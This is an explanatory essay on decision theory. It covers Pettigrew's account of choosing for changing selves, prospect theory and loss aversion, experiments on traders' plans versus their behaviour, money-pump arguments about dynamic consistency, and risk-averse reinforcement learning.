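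We could also look for outcomes whose value hasn't changed. Aneri may say that chocolate ice cream matters to her as much as it ever did. But a full description of any outcome includes her job as well as her dessert, and she now values her job differently. So she can mean at most that chocolate still adds as much value to an outcome as before, which fixes the unit of the scale but not its zero.

Pettigrew's solution is to compare changes in utility over time with differences in utility at a single time. Suppose Aneri now assigns a utility of 3 to unemployment, 4 to police work and 8 to conservation. Later, as an officer, she judges that police work has risen by as much as the old gap between conservation and unemployment, which makes it worth 4 + 5 = 9. She also judges that conservation has fallen by as much as the old gap between conservation and police work, which makes it worth 8 − 4 =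 4. These two values fix her whole new utility function, just as two known temperatures fix a thermometer's scale.

This is less demanding for her than rating the absolute strength of her desires. But only an officer who remembers her old values can make these comparisons, and Aneri has to choose before she becomes one. She must predict what she would say, or ask officers who have been through the change.

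### Weights for past and future selves

Many philosophers would give past selves no weight. Richard Brandt thought it strange for people to decide partly by what they wanted ten years ago. An apparent counterexample is the case of a lifelong atheist who, terrified on his deathbed, wants to call a priest. If only his present and future values count, it seems he should. Pettigrew doesn't rely on this case, because he suspects that the man still holds his old values and that fear is tempting him to act against them.

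Pettigrew relies instead on sacrifice. If a student's grandmother did hard manual work and gave up painting to help educate the family, and hoped the student would go to university, it is reasonable for the student to give her wish some weight even after her death. Pettigrew's Blandine is in a similar position. For years she wanted to be a musician, and she gave up time with friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to use the university place she earned to study particle physics.

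Suppose physics is worth 7 and joining a band 5 to her present and future selves, but 2 and 10 to her past selves. If her past selves get a total weight of p, physics is worth 7 − 5p and the band 5 + 5p, so she should join the band if p is more than 0.2.

One might object that the grandmother never gave up her wish, whereas Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that each of Blandine's past selves kept its values as long as it existed. His reply is convincing only if we take the idea of a group of selves quite literally.

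Pettigrew weights future selves using Derek Parfit's idea of psychological connectedness, the extent to which two selves share memories, beliefs and values. The more closely a future self is connected to the present one, the more weight it should get. Suppose again that Aneri would spend one year in the police with her present values and 29 with an officer's values. If the years count equally, her later selves have 97% of the weight and she should join. If each year counts for 90% as much as the one before, her later selves have about 90% of the weight and she should still join. If each year counts for only 70% as much, they have about 70% and she should choose conservation. If the job would change her more, her later selves would be less connected to her present self and their values would count for less, so a drastic change is harder to justify by its results.

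Pettigrew presents these as considerations, not requirements of rationality. A person may weight all her selves equally, but she doesn't have to, since equal weighting might alienate her from her own decisions.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this freedom in setting weights means the theory offers little practical guidance. In the published book, Fernando can commit now to giving 10% of his pension to effective charities. He likes the idea, but knows that once he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Connectedness favours his present self, so he should commit. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer the charities later. The same reasoning tells her to choose the portraits, although her later values might deserve more weight because they seem morally better.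 Pettigrew's theory can give them more weight, but only because it allows almost any weights.

The view rules out some choices. If police work were worth 4 to Aneri now and 7 later, no weights could make it better than conservation at 8. But when the selves disagree about which option is better, the weights determine the choice, and Burri doubts that any decision theory could do much better.

### Values that a person cannot know in advance

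L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty, which comes from transformative experiences. These teach a person something she could not have learned in any other way, and they also change what she values. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. Someone who has never had a child can't know what being a parent will be like for her, so she doesn't know its utility and apparently can't calculate whether to have a child. Paul suggests that she decide by how much she values discovering what it is like. Pettigrew objects that this ignores most of what is at stake, including whether she will enjoy being a parent.

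His own answer amounts to using her adaptive utility for being a parent. Suppose 30% of parents value being a parent at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. If she has no better evidence about herself, she can use these figures as probabilities, which gives an expected utility of −0.8. The method also affects Aneri's choice. If there is only a 70% chance that police work will change her values, and its utility will otherwise stay at 4, then its expected utility is 4 + 3.5w. Even if her future self gets all the weight, this is only 7.5, which is below 8, so she should choose conservation.

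Paul replies that a person who decides this way lets statistics about strangers replace her own point of view, so the choice isn't authentically hers. Pettigrew thinks this is a misdescription, because the would-be parent is using other people's experience as evidence of what her own values will be. Someone who adopts the majority's moral opinions, by contrast, has stopped consulting her own values.

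Moss objects that such probabilities aren't knowledge, and that important decisions should rest on knowledge. The figures for all parents may differ from those for adoptive parents, or for parents with little family support. Pettigrew agrees that a careful person should allow for this, but he thinks Moss's standard is too high. A doctor who knows only that a treatment works in 98% of cases would also fall short of that standard, so the problem is not specific to transformative choices.

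Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, questions how Pettigrew measures utilities. Pettigrew uses the gambles a person would accept, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, and this method assumes that a chance of something matters only as a means of getting it. But mountaineers value a climb partly because it is dangerous, and a safe version would be a different experience. A teacher may also take pride in still caring about her students in a job that could have made her cynical. Pettigrew concedes that the method sometimes fails. If Randell is right, it will fail most often for the life-changing choices that Pettigrew's theory is meant to handle.

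### When a finer description reverses the choice

Matthias Hild pointed out that averages like Pettigrew's can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. This happens with the two friends and their restaurants. If we describe the outcomes only as "Italian" and "Thai", each friend's utility for a restaurant is the average over the two menus, and Italian wins by 2.9 to 2.4. If we describe the same outcomes in more detail by including the dishes, Thai wins by 4 to 2.5.

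The same thing can happen to a single person. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. Being her parent would be worth 2 to him at every stage, and not adopting is worth 1, so he should adopt. But he would come to value most whichever temperament he believed she had at the time, and his belief would sometimes be wrong. If the outcomes specify whether she is an introvert or an extrovert, and his selves at different times have equal weight, adopting is worth 0, so he should not adopt.

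Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's past, present or possible future selves cares about. Further detail then changes none of their utilities, so it can't reverse the choice. This settles which answer is correct in principle, but to find that answer, a person would need to know what every self she might become would care about, which is difficult when the choice is transformative. She may never know whether one more detail would have changed the result.

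### Paying to change one's mind twice

If the weights depend on closeness to the present self, they shift as time passes. Arif Ahmed objects that this leaves a person open to exploitation. Suppose, in Fernando's pension case, that giving to charity has a utility of 8 for him now and the portraits 4, and that these figures will be reversed once he retires. At both times he gives three quarters of the weight to the self who is choosing and one quarter to the other. His weighted totals are therefore 7 for the charities and 5 for the portraits now, and the reverse after he retires.

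The pension company has put him down for the portraits, but will change this at any time for a fee that lowers his utility by 1 on either set of values. He pays to switch to the charities, since 7 − 1 is more than 5. After he retires, he pays to switch back for the same reason. He ends up with his original arrangement but has paid two fees, which is worse by both his earlier and his later values. If he had kept three quarters of the weight on his younger self throughout, he would have paid only once.

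A sophisticated Fernando would avoid this particular trap, because he would foresee the second switch and refuse to pay for the first. He might also pay up to 2 to make the gift to charity irreversible, as the scheme in Pettigrew's example does.

Pettigrew answers the general charge by denying that being exploitable makes a person irrational. This fits his view of a person as a group. If a company's new director pays to reverse her predecessor's decision, the company loses money, but each director may have acted sensibly. Someone who thinks of Fernando as a single agent will find the loss harder to excuse, because the same man pays both fees.

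## How risk aversion and risk proneness shift with probabilities and past results

Fernando pays both fees because his values change. But people also switch between caution and gambling without any change in their values, depending on the odds and on whether they have just won or lost. Foragers can do this while pursuing a single fixed goal, survival, but most psychologists and economists think humans do it because they treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are and judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point.

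### Why one utility curve is not enough

A concave utility function allows only risk aversion, and a convex one only risk proneness. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, found both attitudes in the same 25 graduate students. Their median certainty equivalent for a 1% chance of $200 was $10, five times the average payoff. For a 99% chance of $200 it was $188, which is $10 below the average.

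These two answers don't refute expected utility theory, because a curve that bends upward for small sums and downward for large ones would fit them. But no curve fits the results of an experiment by Prelec, which Tversky and Kahneman also describe. Most people preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. Most also preferred a gamble with a 1% chance of $30,000 and a 32% chance of $20,000 to one with a 34% chance of $20,000. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, these preferences require

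0.02 × u(20,000) > 0.01 × u(30,000)

0.01 × u(30,000) + 0.32 × u(20,000) > 0.34 × u(20,000)

The first line implies that u(30,000) is less than twice u(20,000), and the second implies that it is more than twice. In expected utility theory, giving up two percentage points of a chance of $20,000 for one point of a chance of $30,000 is the same trade whether the chance of $20,000 starts at 2% or 34%, but most people accept it only when it starts at 34%.

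Tversky and Kahneman also tested the independence condition on 156 money managers, using bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The managers first chose between $25,000 for certain and a bet that paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. The sure sum was chosen by 68%. In the second problem, both options instead paid nothing if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, and 77% chose the one that could pay $75,000. The change affected both options equally, so by independence it should not have altered anyone's choice. Yet 53% of the managers switched from the safer option in the first problem to the riskier one in the second.

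### Rank-dependent utility

Replacing each probability p with a decision weight w(p), as Kahneman and Tversky did in the original 1979 version of prospect theory, can make a worse gamble look better. Suppose someone has a linear utility function and gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.055 and a 10% chance a weight of 0.186. She values a ticket with a 10% chance of £100 at 18.6. A second ticket splits that 10% into ten separate 1% chances of winning £91, £92 and so on up to £100. It is clearly worse, but each prize gets a weight of 0.055, so she values it at 52.5. Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people notice and reject such options before they weigh them up.

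Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, avoids the problem by applying w to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The value of a gamble is

Σ [ w(chance of xᵢ or better) − w(chance of better than xᵢ) ] × u(xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the outcomes xᵢ. The ten prizes now share a total weight of 0.186, so the second ticket is worth slightly less than the first. If w(p) = p for every p, the formula reduces to expected utility.

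Tversky and Kahneman used the weighting function

w(p) = p^γ / [ p^γ + (1 − p)^γ ]^(1/γ)

and estimated a median γ of 0.61 for gains. With this value, raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 10% adds 0.19 to its weight, and raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.29, but raising it from 30% to 40% adds only 0.05. People with such weights care a great deal about the difference between impossible and possible, and between probable and certain, but not much about differences in between. Even with a linear utility function, such a person values a 1% chance of £100 at £5.50 and a 95% chance at £79. She is risk prone about the first and risk averse about the second.

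### Gains, losses and the fourfold pattern

Tversky and Kahneman's revised theory, cumulative prospect theory, applies rank-dependent weights to gains and losses separately. It measures both from a reference point, which is often what the person has at the moment. The value of an outcome x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The numbers are median estimates from their experiment. The exponent of 0.88 represents diminishing sensitivity, which means that the difference between gaining £10 and £20 matters more than the difference between gaining £110 and £120. The same is true of losses, so the curve is concave above the reference point and convex below it. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, making a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain. The median exponent in the weighting function was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

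To find the certainty equivalent of a 1% chance of 100, we multiply its weight, 0.055, by the value of 100, which is 100^0.88 or about 57.5. This gives about 3.2, which is the value of a sure gain of about 3.7. The table gives the results of the same calculation for four gambles.

| Gamble | Average result | Certainty equivalent | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of gaining 100 | 1 | 3.7 | Risk prone |
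| 95% chance of gaining 100 | 95 | 76.9 | Risk averse |
| 1% chance of losing 100 | −1 | −2.6 | Risk averse |
| 95% chance of losing 100 | −95 | −83.1 | Risk prone |

The same person would therefore pay 3 for a lottery ticket worth 1 on average, and 2 for insurance against an average loss of 1. She would accept a sure 80 instead of a 95% chance of gaining 100, but would rather run a 95% risk of losing 100 than accept a sure loss of 90. Loss aversion does not affect these four choices, because none of the gambles mixes gains with losses.

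The formula fits the students' answers well. Their median certainty equivalents were $78 for a 95% chance of gaining $100 and −$84 for a 95% chance of losing $100. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four attitudes. Tversky and Kahneman did not pay the students according to their choices, though they cite other experiments in which paying people made little difference.

Rank-dependent utility without a reference point can also produce the four attitudes in the table, but it does not fit how the students valued an even chance of losing $100. If a person gives the better of two equally likely outcomes a weight of 0.42, she must give the worse one 0.58. With a linear utility function, she would value this gamble at −$58. The students' median was −$42, and according to Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, all 25 of them gave an even chance a weight below 0.5 for both losses and gains.

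Tversky and Kahneman's results for mixed gambles are further evidence of a reference point. In one problem, students started with an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. If the possible loss rose by $30, to $50, the median student wanted the possible win to rise by $62 in compensation. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to all the outcomes, so that nobody could lose anything, the median student wanted only $29 for the same $30 reduction in the worse outcome. A person's total wealth is much the same in both problems, so a utility function for wealth cannot easily explain the difference.

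The estimate of loss aversion may not apply to people in general. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues measured loss aversion in three representative surveys of the US population with 3,000 participants and real incentives. They found about half of the population is loss tolerant, and many participants accepted gambles with a negative average payoff. Experts had predicted that 70–90% would be loss averse. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which may be why experiments on students find so much of it.

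### House money and breaking even

If people measure gains and losses from a reference point, their attitude to a gamble can depend on what happened before it. In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson (1990) found two such effects in experiments with real money. People took more risks after a gain, as if they were playing with the casino's money. After a loss, they were especially attracted to gambles that offered a chance to break even.

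*Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020) describes a model that produces both effects. A gambler keeps a mental account of her gains and losses since she started playing. Losses that only use up earlier winnings count at face value, but any further losses count λ times as much, where λ is her degree of loss aversion. Gains that make up for earlier losses also count λ times as much as other gains.

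Suppose λ is 2 and a gambler can take an even chance of winning £30 or losing £20. Her decision depends on her account:

- **Level.** The bet is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 2 × 20 = −5, so she refuses it.
- **£20 ahead.** Her winnings cover the whole loss, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5 and she accepts it.
- **£20 behind.** The first £20 of a win would make up for her losses and so count as 40. The bet is worth 0.5 × (40 + 10) − 0.5 × 2 × 20 = 5, and again she accepts it.

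Prospect theory predicts that a gambler who is ahead will instead become more cautious, because her winnings put her on the concave part of its value function. Field evidence is mixed. Merkle and colleagues cite a study of horse racing in which bettors took more risk after a gain, and two studies of futures traders with conflicting results. One found that traders with gains in the morning took less risk in the afternoon, and the other found that they took more.

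Some of the confusion may come from using one name for two effects. *Windfall Gains and House Money* distinguishes money people win by gambling from money an experimenter gives them. It reports that windfalls consistently increase risk tolerance, but that a true house-money effect is much less common.

### Losses on paper and losses paid

Studies of losses also conflict, with some finding that people take more risk after a loss and others that they take less. In *The Realization Effect*, Imas (2016) argued that the response depends on whether the loss has been realised, meaning that the money has changed hands. In mental accounting terms, paying up closes the account, so the next gamble starts from zero. A gambler who is £20 behind would therefore accept a bet while her loss is only on paper but refuse the same bet after paying.

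In Imas's first experiment, participants could bet on four rolls of a die, and each bet had a one in six chance of paying seven times the stake. After the third roll, one group settled up with the experimenter, while the other only learned their balance. On average, participants who had lost all three bets reduced their stake on the last roll by 15 cents if they had settled up and raised it by 23 cents if they had not.

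Merkle and colleagues repeated the experiment with 203 people and found a weaker effect. After three losses, participants who had already paid what they lost reduced their stakes by 12 cents, while those who had not yet paid raised theirs by only 4 cents. This difference of 16 cents, compared with 38 in Imas's study, was not statistically significant. The replication therefore gives little support to the idea that paper losses make people bet more to win their money back.

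For gains, however, the difference was 22 cents and statistically significant. Participants who had not realised their gains rarely staked more than they had won, as we would expect if they were gambling with house money. Losses still affected participants after being realised, as they then staked 22 cents less than they had on the first roll.

The effect may also depend on the kind of gamble. Merkle and colleagues ran two more experiments with 304 people, in which the bets had either symmetric outcomes or a large chance of a small gain and a small chance of a larger loss. Neither showed a significant difference between paper and realised results. *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (Nielsen, 2019) also found little difference for the second kind of bet, with people taking more risk after a gain and less after a loss. A gambler who is behind can hope to recover everything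 with one win if it pays seven times the stake, but not if it pays only slightly more than the stake.

Most gamblers' losses stay on paper while they play. *Clean Slate* notes that casinos and laboratories usually show a balance that goes up and down with each result. Investors have more chances to realise their losses. *Fully Closed Individual Responses to Realized Gains and Losses* uses the forced closure of mutual funds to show that investors, too, treat realised losses differently from paper ones.

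### Planning to cut losses, then chasing them

These experiments compare people's choices after different results but don't show what people had planned to do. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) compares plans with behaviour, using the records of 187,521 traders at an online brokerage and a series of experiments with 2,621 people.

The brokerage offered contracts on price movements, mostly in currencies. Whenever traders opened a position, they had to set a loss limit and a gain limit at which it would close automatically. They could change these limits later or close the position by hand. Heimer and colleagues call a plan "loss-exit" if the loss limit is closer to the opening price than the gain limit, and "gain-exit" if the gain limit is closer. For example, a trader with a loss-exit plan might sell after losing 10% or gaining 20%. Among the traders,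 46% most often chose loss-exit plans and 32% most often chose gain-exit plans. The other 22% usually set equal limits, which was the brokerage's default.

Traders' actual behavior was closer to the opposite. When a position was losing money, they most often moved the loss limit further away. When it was making money, they usually closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit. They did the same with positions that had started with loss-exit plans. At the start, the median position's gain limit was 3.94 percentage points further away than its loss limit, after allowing for borrowed money. By the time traders closed their positions, the median loss limit was 5.46 points further away than the gain limit. Fewer than 40% of positions ended in a loss, but the losses were much larger than the gains.

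Heimer and colleagues couldn't observe what the traders believed about future prices, and the traders knew from the start that their limits weren't binding. The main experiment removed both problems. It offered 295 people a bet with an even chance of winning or losing 50 cents, and divided them into three groups:

- **One bet.** These participants could take the bet once or keep their 50 cents.
- **A sequence.** These participants received $13 and could take the bet up to 26 times. They learned the result of each bet before deciding whether to continue, and the game ended when they declined.
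- **A binding plan.** These participants could play the same sequence, but first had to set a loss limit and a gain limit, which they could not change.

Among those with binding plans who chose to play, 84% had a loss-exit plan and 7% had a gain-exit plan. On average, they planned to stop after losing $4.20 or winning $7.99. Their plans made them 12 percentage points more likely to continue beyond the third round if they won the first bet than if they lost it. Participants who decided as they went along were 27 points less likely to continue if they won the first bet than if they lost it.

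About 95% of participants chose to play the sequence of bets when they could bind themselves to a plan, compared with 82% when they could not. Heimer and colleagues infer that some people are sophisticated, meaning that they foresee they might not follow their plans. But most people who could not bind themselves still played. When people could take the bet only once, the share who took it was at least 20 percentage points lower than in either of the other groups.

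Further experiments ruled out several simpler explanations. One was that participants mistakenly thought cutting their losses would increase their average winnings from a fair bet. When Heimer and colleagues told a new group that this was impossible, the proportion who played stayed at about 95%. Another was that participants treated the $13 as house money. Framing the choice without an initial gift of money reduced the proportion who took the single bet to 24%, but the differences between the groups remained.

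People may also rely too much on limits they are free to change. In another experiment, 149 people set limits before learning whether the limits would be binding. Those with non-binding limits were about as willing to play as those with binding ones, but 81% of those who reached a non-binding limit kept playing. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment". They warn that a European rule requiring brokers to tell clients when their portfolios have lost 10% could encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid, because the alert resembles a loss limit but does not stop anyone from carrying on.

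### Why curvature or weighting alone does not fit

Heimer and colleagues argue that neither expected utility theory nor probability weighting without a reference point can explain these results. To see why, suppose an agent plays a shorter game with up to two bets, each with an even chance of winning or losing £10. She can plan to stop after a loss but continue after a win, which gives her a 1/4 chance of gaining £20, a 1/4 chance of ending level and a 1/2 chance of losing £10. Or she can plan to stop after a win but continue after a loss, which swaps the gains and losses. Refusing to play is worth 0.

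The table compares three agents. The first maximises expected utility with prospect theory's curve, x^0.88 for gains and −(−x)^0.88 for losses. The second has a linear utility function and applies Tversky and Kahneman's weights for gains to all outcomes by rank. The third uses both the curve and those weights, but applies the weights to gains and losses separately. For simplicity, none is loss averse.

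| Agent | Value of planning to stop after a loss | Value of planning to stop after a win | What she does after a win | What she does after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve only | −0.30 | 0.30 | Stops | Bets again |
| Weighting only | 0.02 | −4.43 | Stops | Stops |
| Both | 0.87 | −0.87 | Stops | Bets again |

The first agent behaves like the participants, but she plans to do so from the start. Any expected utility maximiser with a single best plan would likewise act as she had planned. The value of her plan is the sum of its value after a win and its value after a loss, each multiplied by the probability of that result. The best plan therefore includes the best choice after each result, and she still prefers that choice when the result arrives, so she would never need to bind herself to the plan.

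The second agent makes the right plan, because a 1/4 chance of winning £20 gets a weight of 0.29. But once she has won or lost the first bet, she faces an ordinary even-chance bet and gives the better outcome a weight of only 0.42, so she stops in both cases. Like the participants, she breaks her plan to continue after a win, but she does not chase her losses.

Only the third agent fits all the results. At the start, a plan to stop after a loss turns two even-chance bets into a small chance of a large win, which she overweights. After the first bet, she faces an even chance, so probability weighting matters less and her choice depends more on the curve of her value function, which makes her cautious when she is ahead and willing to gamble when she is behind. She is indifferent to a single bet of £10, but a sequence is worth 0.87 to her if she can commit to her plan. If she can't commit, she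 refuses to play if she is sophisticated. If she is naive, she plays and ends up with the gamble that she valued at −0.87. With more rounds, a loss-averse agent may also want to play, because she can plan for even larger wins.

Present bias cannot explain the results either. It might make people play longer than they intended, but it would not make them stop early after wins and late after losses.

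To check that people were attracted by the small chance of a large win, Heimer and colleagues offered 148 people a choice between a sure sum and two single gambles. One gamble had the kind of outcomes that participants' plans would have produced, and the other had the kind that their actual behaviour produced. About 76% of people chose a gamble, and 77% of these chose the one based on the plans.

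The explanation depends on people counting their gains and losses from the start of the game. Heimer and colleagues note that if participants had started counting afresh after each bet, the predictions would not match their behavior. Cumulative prospect theory can also predict too much gambling. According to Ebert and Strack, a naive person who follows it in continuous time without a deadline will gamble until she goes bankrupt.

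The agent's value function, weights and reference point stay the same throughout the game. She changes her mind because the first bet changed the probabilities. As with Strotz's spender, this leaves open whether we should help her keep to her plan. Heimer and colleagues tried to answer this by asking another 160 people, after the first bet, to state the most they were willing to gain or lose in total. Like the original plans, their answers set much larger limits for gains than for losses. Heimer and colleagues therefore treat the plans as the better guide to what people want, and the later choices as costly mistakes. But the new question closely resembles the one that produced the plans, so similar answers are not strong evidence that the plans are right.

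### How stable a person's attitude to risk is over the years

Attitudes to risk depend heavily on the odds and on recent results, and Tversky and Kahneman found little sign of a lasting trait that makes some people bolder than others in every situation. When students valued the same gamble in two sessions several days apart, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55. Students' willingness to take risks for likely gains was also barely related to their willingness to take risks for likely losses. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion or risk proneness.

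A sample of 25 students was too small to detect a weak trait. Much larger studies have since followed people over time. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 33 long-running surveys of 579,114 people. The surveys used 358 measures of three types: people's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks, reports of how often they did risky things, and choices between gambles or similar tasks. The team calculated 74,264 correlations between people's answers at different times.

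Bagaïni and colleagues found that how people described themselves and their habits was more stable than their choices in behavioural tasks. Stability also varied with age and with the kind of risk, such as investing or drinking. The measures agreed poorly with one another, so someone who looks bold on one may look cautious on another.

Pedroni and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion by comparing several methods of measuring risk attitudes. Participants' results were inconsistent between methods, even when the researchers only ranked participants by boldness or fitted cumulative prospect theory to their choices. This was partly because people used different strategies in different tasks. The researchers suggest that people may construct their risk preferences when asked about them, instead of consulting existing ones.

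Other results from the same period give more support to the idea that risk preference is a lasting trait. According to the Universität Basel, research on over 1,500 people found a general factor of risk preference that is stable over time, much like the general factor in intelligence tests. Poor agreement between measures does not rule out such a factor, because it could influence many measures slightly while each also reflects the particular task or kind of risk.

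Low stability in gambling tasks is also weak evidence that attitudes to risk change. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.8 as a reasonable benchmark for the correlation between two measurements a week or two apart, and the answers of Tversky and Kahneman's students fell well short of that within days. Suppose a task gives a correlation of 0.55 after a few days and 0.50 after five years. Most of the inconsistency was already present after a few days, so the five years added very little. If a person looks cautious at thirty and bold at forty, we should check how much her answers vary from week to week before concluding that her attitude has changed.

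## Whether a risk-averse plan can stay consistent from step to step

The traders who planned to cut their losses and then let them run could break their plans without changing their attitude to risk. The same can happen with a much simpler attitude, common in finance, which is to judge a gamble by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst results up to some total probability. At a level of 75%, for example, CVaR is the average of the worst 75% of results and leaves out the best 25%.

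Suppose a coin toss gives an agent 0 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she can choose between a sure 10 and an even chance of 8 or 20. Before the toss, she compares two plans:

- **Take the sure 10.** The worst 75% of results consists of all the 0s and half of the 10s, so the CVaR is (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 10) / 0.75 = 3.33.
- **Take the gamble.** The worst 75% consists of the 0s and the 8s, so the CVaR is (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 2.67.

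She therefore plans to take the sure 10. But once the coin lands heads, she no longer risks getting 0. The sure 10 is worth 10, and the gamble is worth (0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 20) / 0.75 = 12, because half of the 20s now fall within the worst 75%. She takes the gamble, although she still looks at the worst 75% of results and values money as before.

CVaR is a special case of rank-dependent utility in which the utility function is linear and the weight w(p) is 0 for any chance p up to 25% and (p − 0.25) / 0.75 above that. Unlike most people in experiments, an agent that maximizes CVaR ignores a small chance of a large prize.

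### Hammond's argument

Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that consistent choice requires expected utility, which rules out preferences like these. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, present his argument as resting on two requirements. The first is dynamic consistency. The second is consequentialism, which here means that an agent's choice depends only on the options still ahead of her, and not on what might have happened instead. (It has little to do with the moral theory of the same name.)

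Suppose she would choose P over Q if offered both. Now suppose she will get this choice with probability p, and otherwise get R. By consequentialism, she will choose P if she reaches the choice. By dynamic consistency, choosing P must also have been the better plan, so she ranks "P with probability p, otherwise R" at least as high as "Q with probability p, otherwise R". This is the independence condition, so if her preferences also meet the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, she must rank gambles by expected utility. In the example, P is the gamble, Q is the sure 10 and R is 0. CVaR reverses the ranking that independence requires.

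The theorem also assumes that the agent has a rule for every finite decision tree, and that the rule always allows at least one option. The summary by Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, which Hammond praised, makes these assumptions explicit. According to a discussion of the summary, they limit the conclusion. Someone who cannot compare two options and picks one arbitrarily behaves like someone who finds them equally good, so the theorem does not show that she must have a complete ranking in mind when she decides.

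An agent who violates independence may also lose money. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* describes a trap that works on the CVaR agent. Suppose she holds the gamble. Before the toss, she pays 0.5 to switch to the sure 10, because 3.33 − 0.5 is more than 2.67. If the coin lands heads, she pays another 1 to switch back, because 12 − 1 is more than 10. She then has her original gamble but has paid 1.5. If the coin lands tails, she has paid 0.5 for nothing. Either way, she would have done better to refuse both trades. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson uses arguments of this kind to defend independence as a requirement of rationality.

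If she is sophisticated, she foresees the second trade and refuses the first. But she then expects to take the gamble, which is worth only 2.67 to her now, so she would pay up to 0.67 before the toss to commit to the sure 10 and avoid choosing after she has seen the coin. By contrast, an expected utility maximiser always seeks free evidence that may bear on her decision, according to a proof by I. J. Good cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

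### Machina's reply

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, keeps dynamic consistency and rejects consequentialism. He argues that an agent who evaluates a gamble as a whole has no reason to ignore part of it once some of the uncertainty is resolved. In his view, the risk she ran is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but is still relevant.

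After heads, Machina's agent still takes account of the 50% chance of 0 she faced before the toss. She therefore compares the same values as before, 3.33 and 2.67, and takes the sure 10. A resolute agent would also take the sure 10, even though she now prefers the gamble. Machina's agent still prefers the sure 10, so she won't pay to switch back to the gamble.

In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. If she had to ignore the toss once the coin had landed, she would want to toss again and would never hand over the treat. It seems more reasonable for her to give it to the winner, because both children have had their chance.

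Gul and Lantto think that examples like this depend on fairness, and so may matter less for a theory of rational choice under risk. They accept that disappointment or relief about what might have happened can affect a choice, but point out that sometimes there is nothing to be disappointed or relieved about. If an option was among the best at the outset and is still available, and the agent has gained no new options, they think that option should still be among the best.

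They prove that if a dynamically consistent agent has continuous preferences and always prefers better odds, she meets this weaker requirement exactly when her preferences satisfy betweenness. Betweenness means that if she is indifferent between two gambles, she is also indifferent between either of them and any random mixture of the two. This condition is weaker than independence, so some theories other than expected utility satisfy it. One is weighted linear utility theory, which Bottomley and Williamson defended in 2024. It lets an agent's attitude to risk vary with what is at stake.

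CVaR violates betweenness. At the 75% level, an even chance of 8 or 14 is worth (0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 14) / 0.75 = 10, the same as a sure 10. But if a coin decides whether she gets the gamble or the sure 10, the worst 75% consists of a 25% chance of 8 and a 50% chance of 10, which is worth 9.33. She is indifferent between the two options, yet she would pay to stop a coin from choosing between them. Machina's reply can make her behaviour consistent, but it doesn't make this preference less odd.

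It is also unclear how far back Machina's agent should look. If the coin toss still matters, every other risk she has ever run might matter too, and nobody could predict her choice without knowing her history. In Hammond's framework, anything that ought to affect a decision belongs in the description of its consequences. "10 after escaping a 50% chance of 0" would then be a different outcome from a plain 10, and Machina's agent could count as an expected utility maximiser. But redescribing outcomes this way would also make the choices of the person in the money pump defensible.

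### Four remedies for learning systems

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A designer who wants a cautious system can apply a risk measure such as CVaR once, to the total reward from a whole run. This is a static risk measure, and it is hard to make the system act on it step by step.

Ideally, the designer would split the static measure into a series of one-step measures of the same general kind. Shapiro and Li (2026) explain in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that this is rarely possible. They consider measures that depend only on the probabilities of the results and are coherent, meaning that they meet four standard conditions (one is that doubling all the results doubles the value). Of these, only the expected value and the worst case can be split in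 this way. CVaR at any level in between cannot, so the designer has to compromise.

One remedy is to replace the static measure with a nested one, which applies CVaR separately at each step, working back from the end. After heads, the gamble is worth 12 and the sure 10 is worth 10, so the system will gamble. Before the toss, it therefore faces an even chance of 0 or 12, which has a CVaR of 0.25 × 12 / 0.75 = 4. It plans to gamble and then does so. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, cite a proof that any time-consistent measure meeting three mild conditions must have this form:

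value = r₁ + ρ₁( r₂ + ρ₂( r₃ + … ) )

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and each ρ is a one-step risk measure. In a Markov decision process, the one-step measures can be chosen so that the only information needed is the system's current state.

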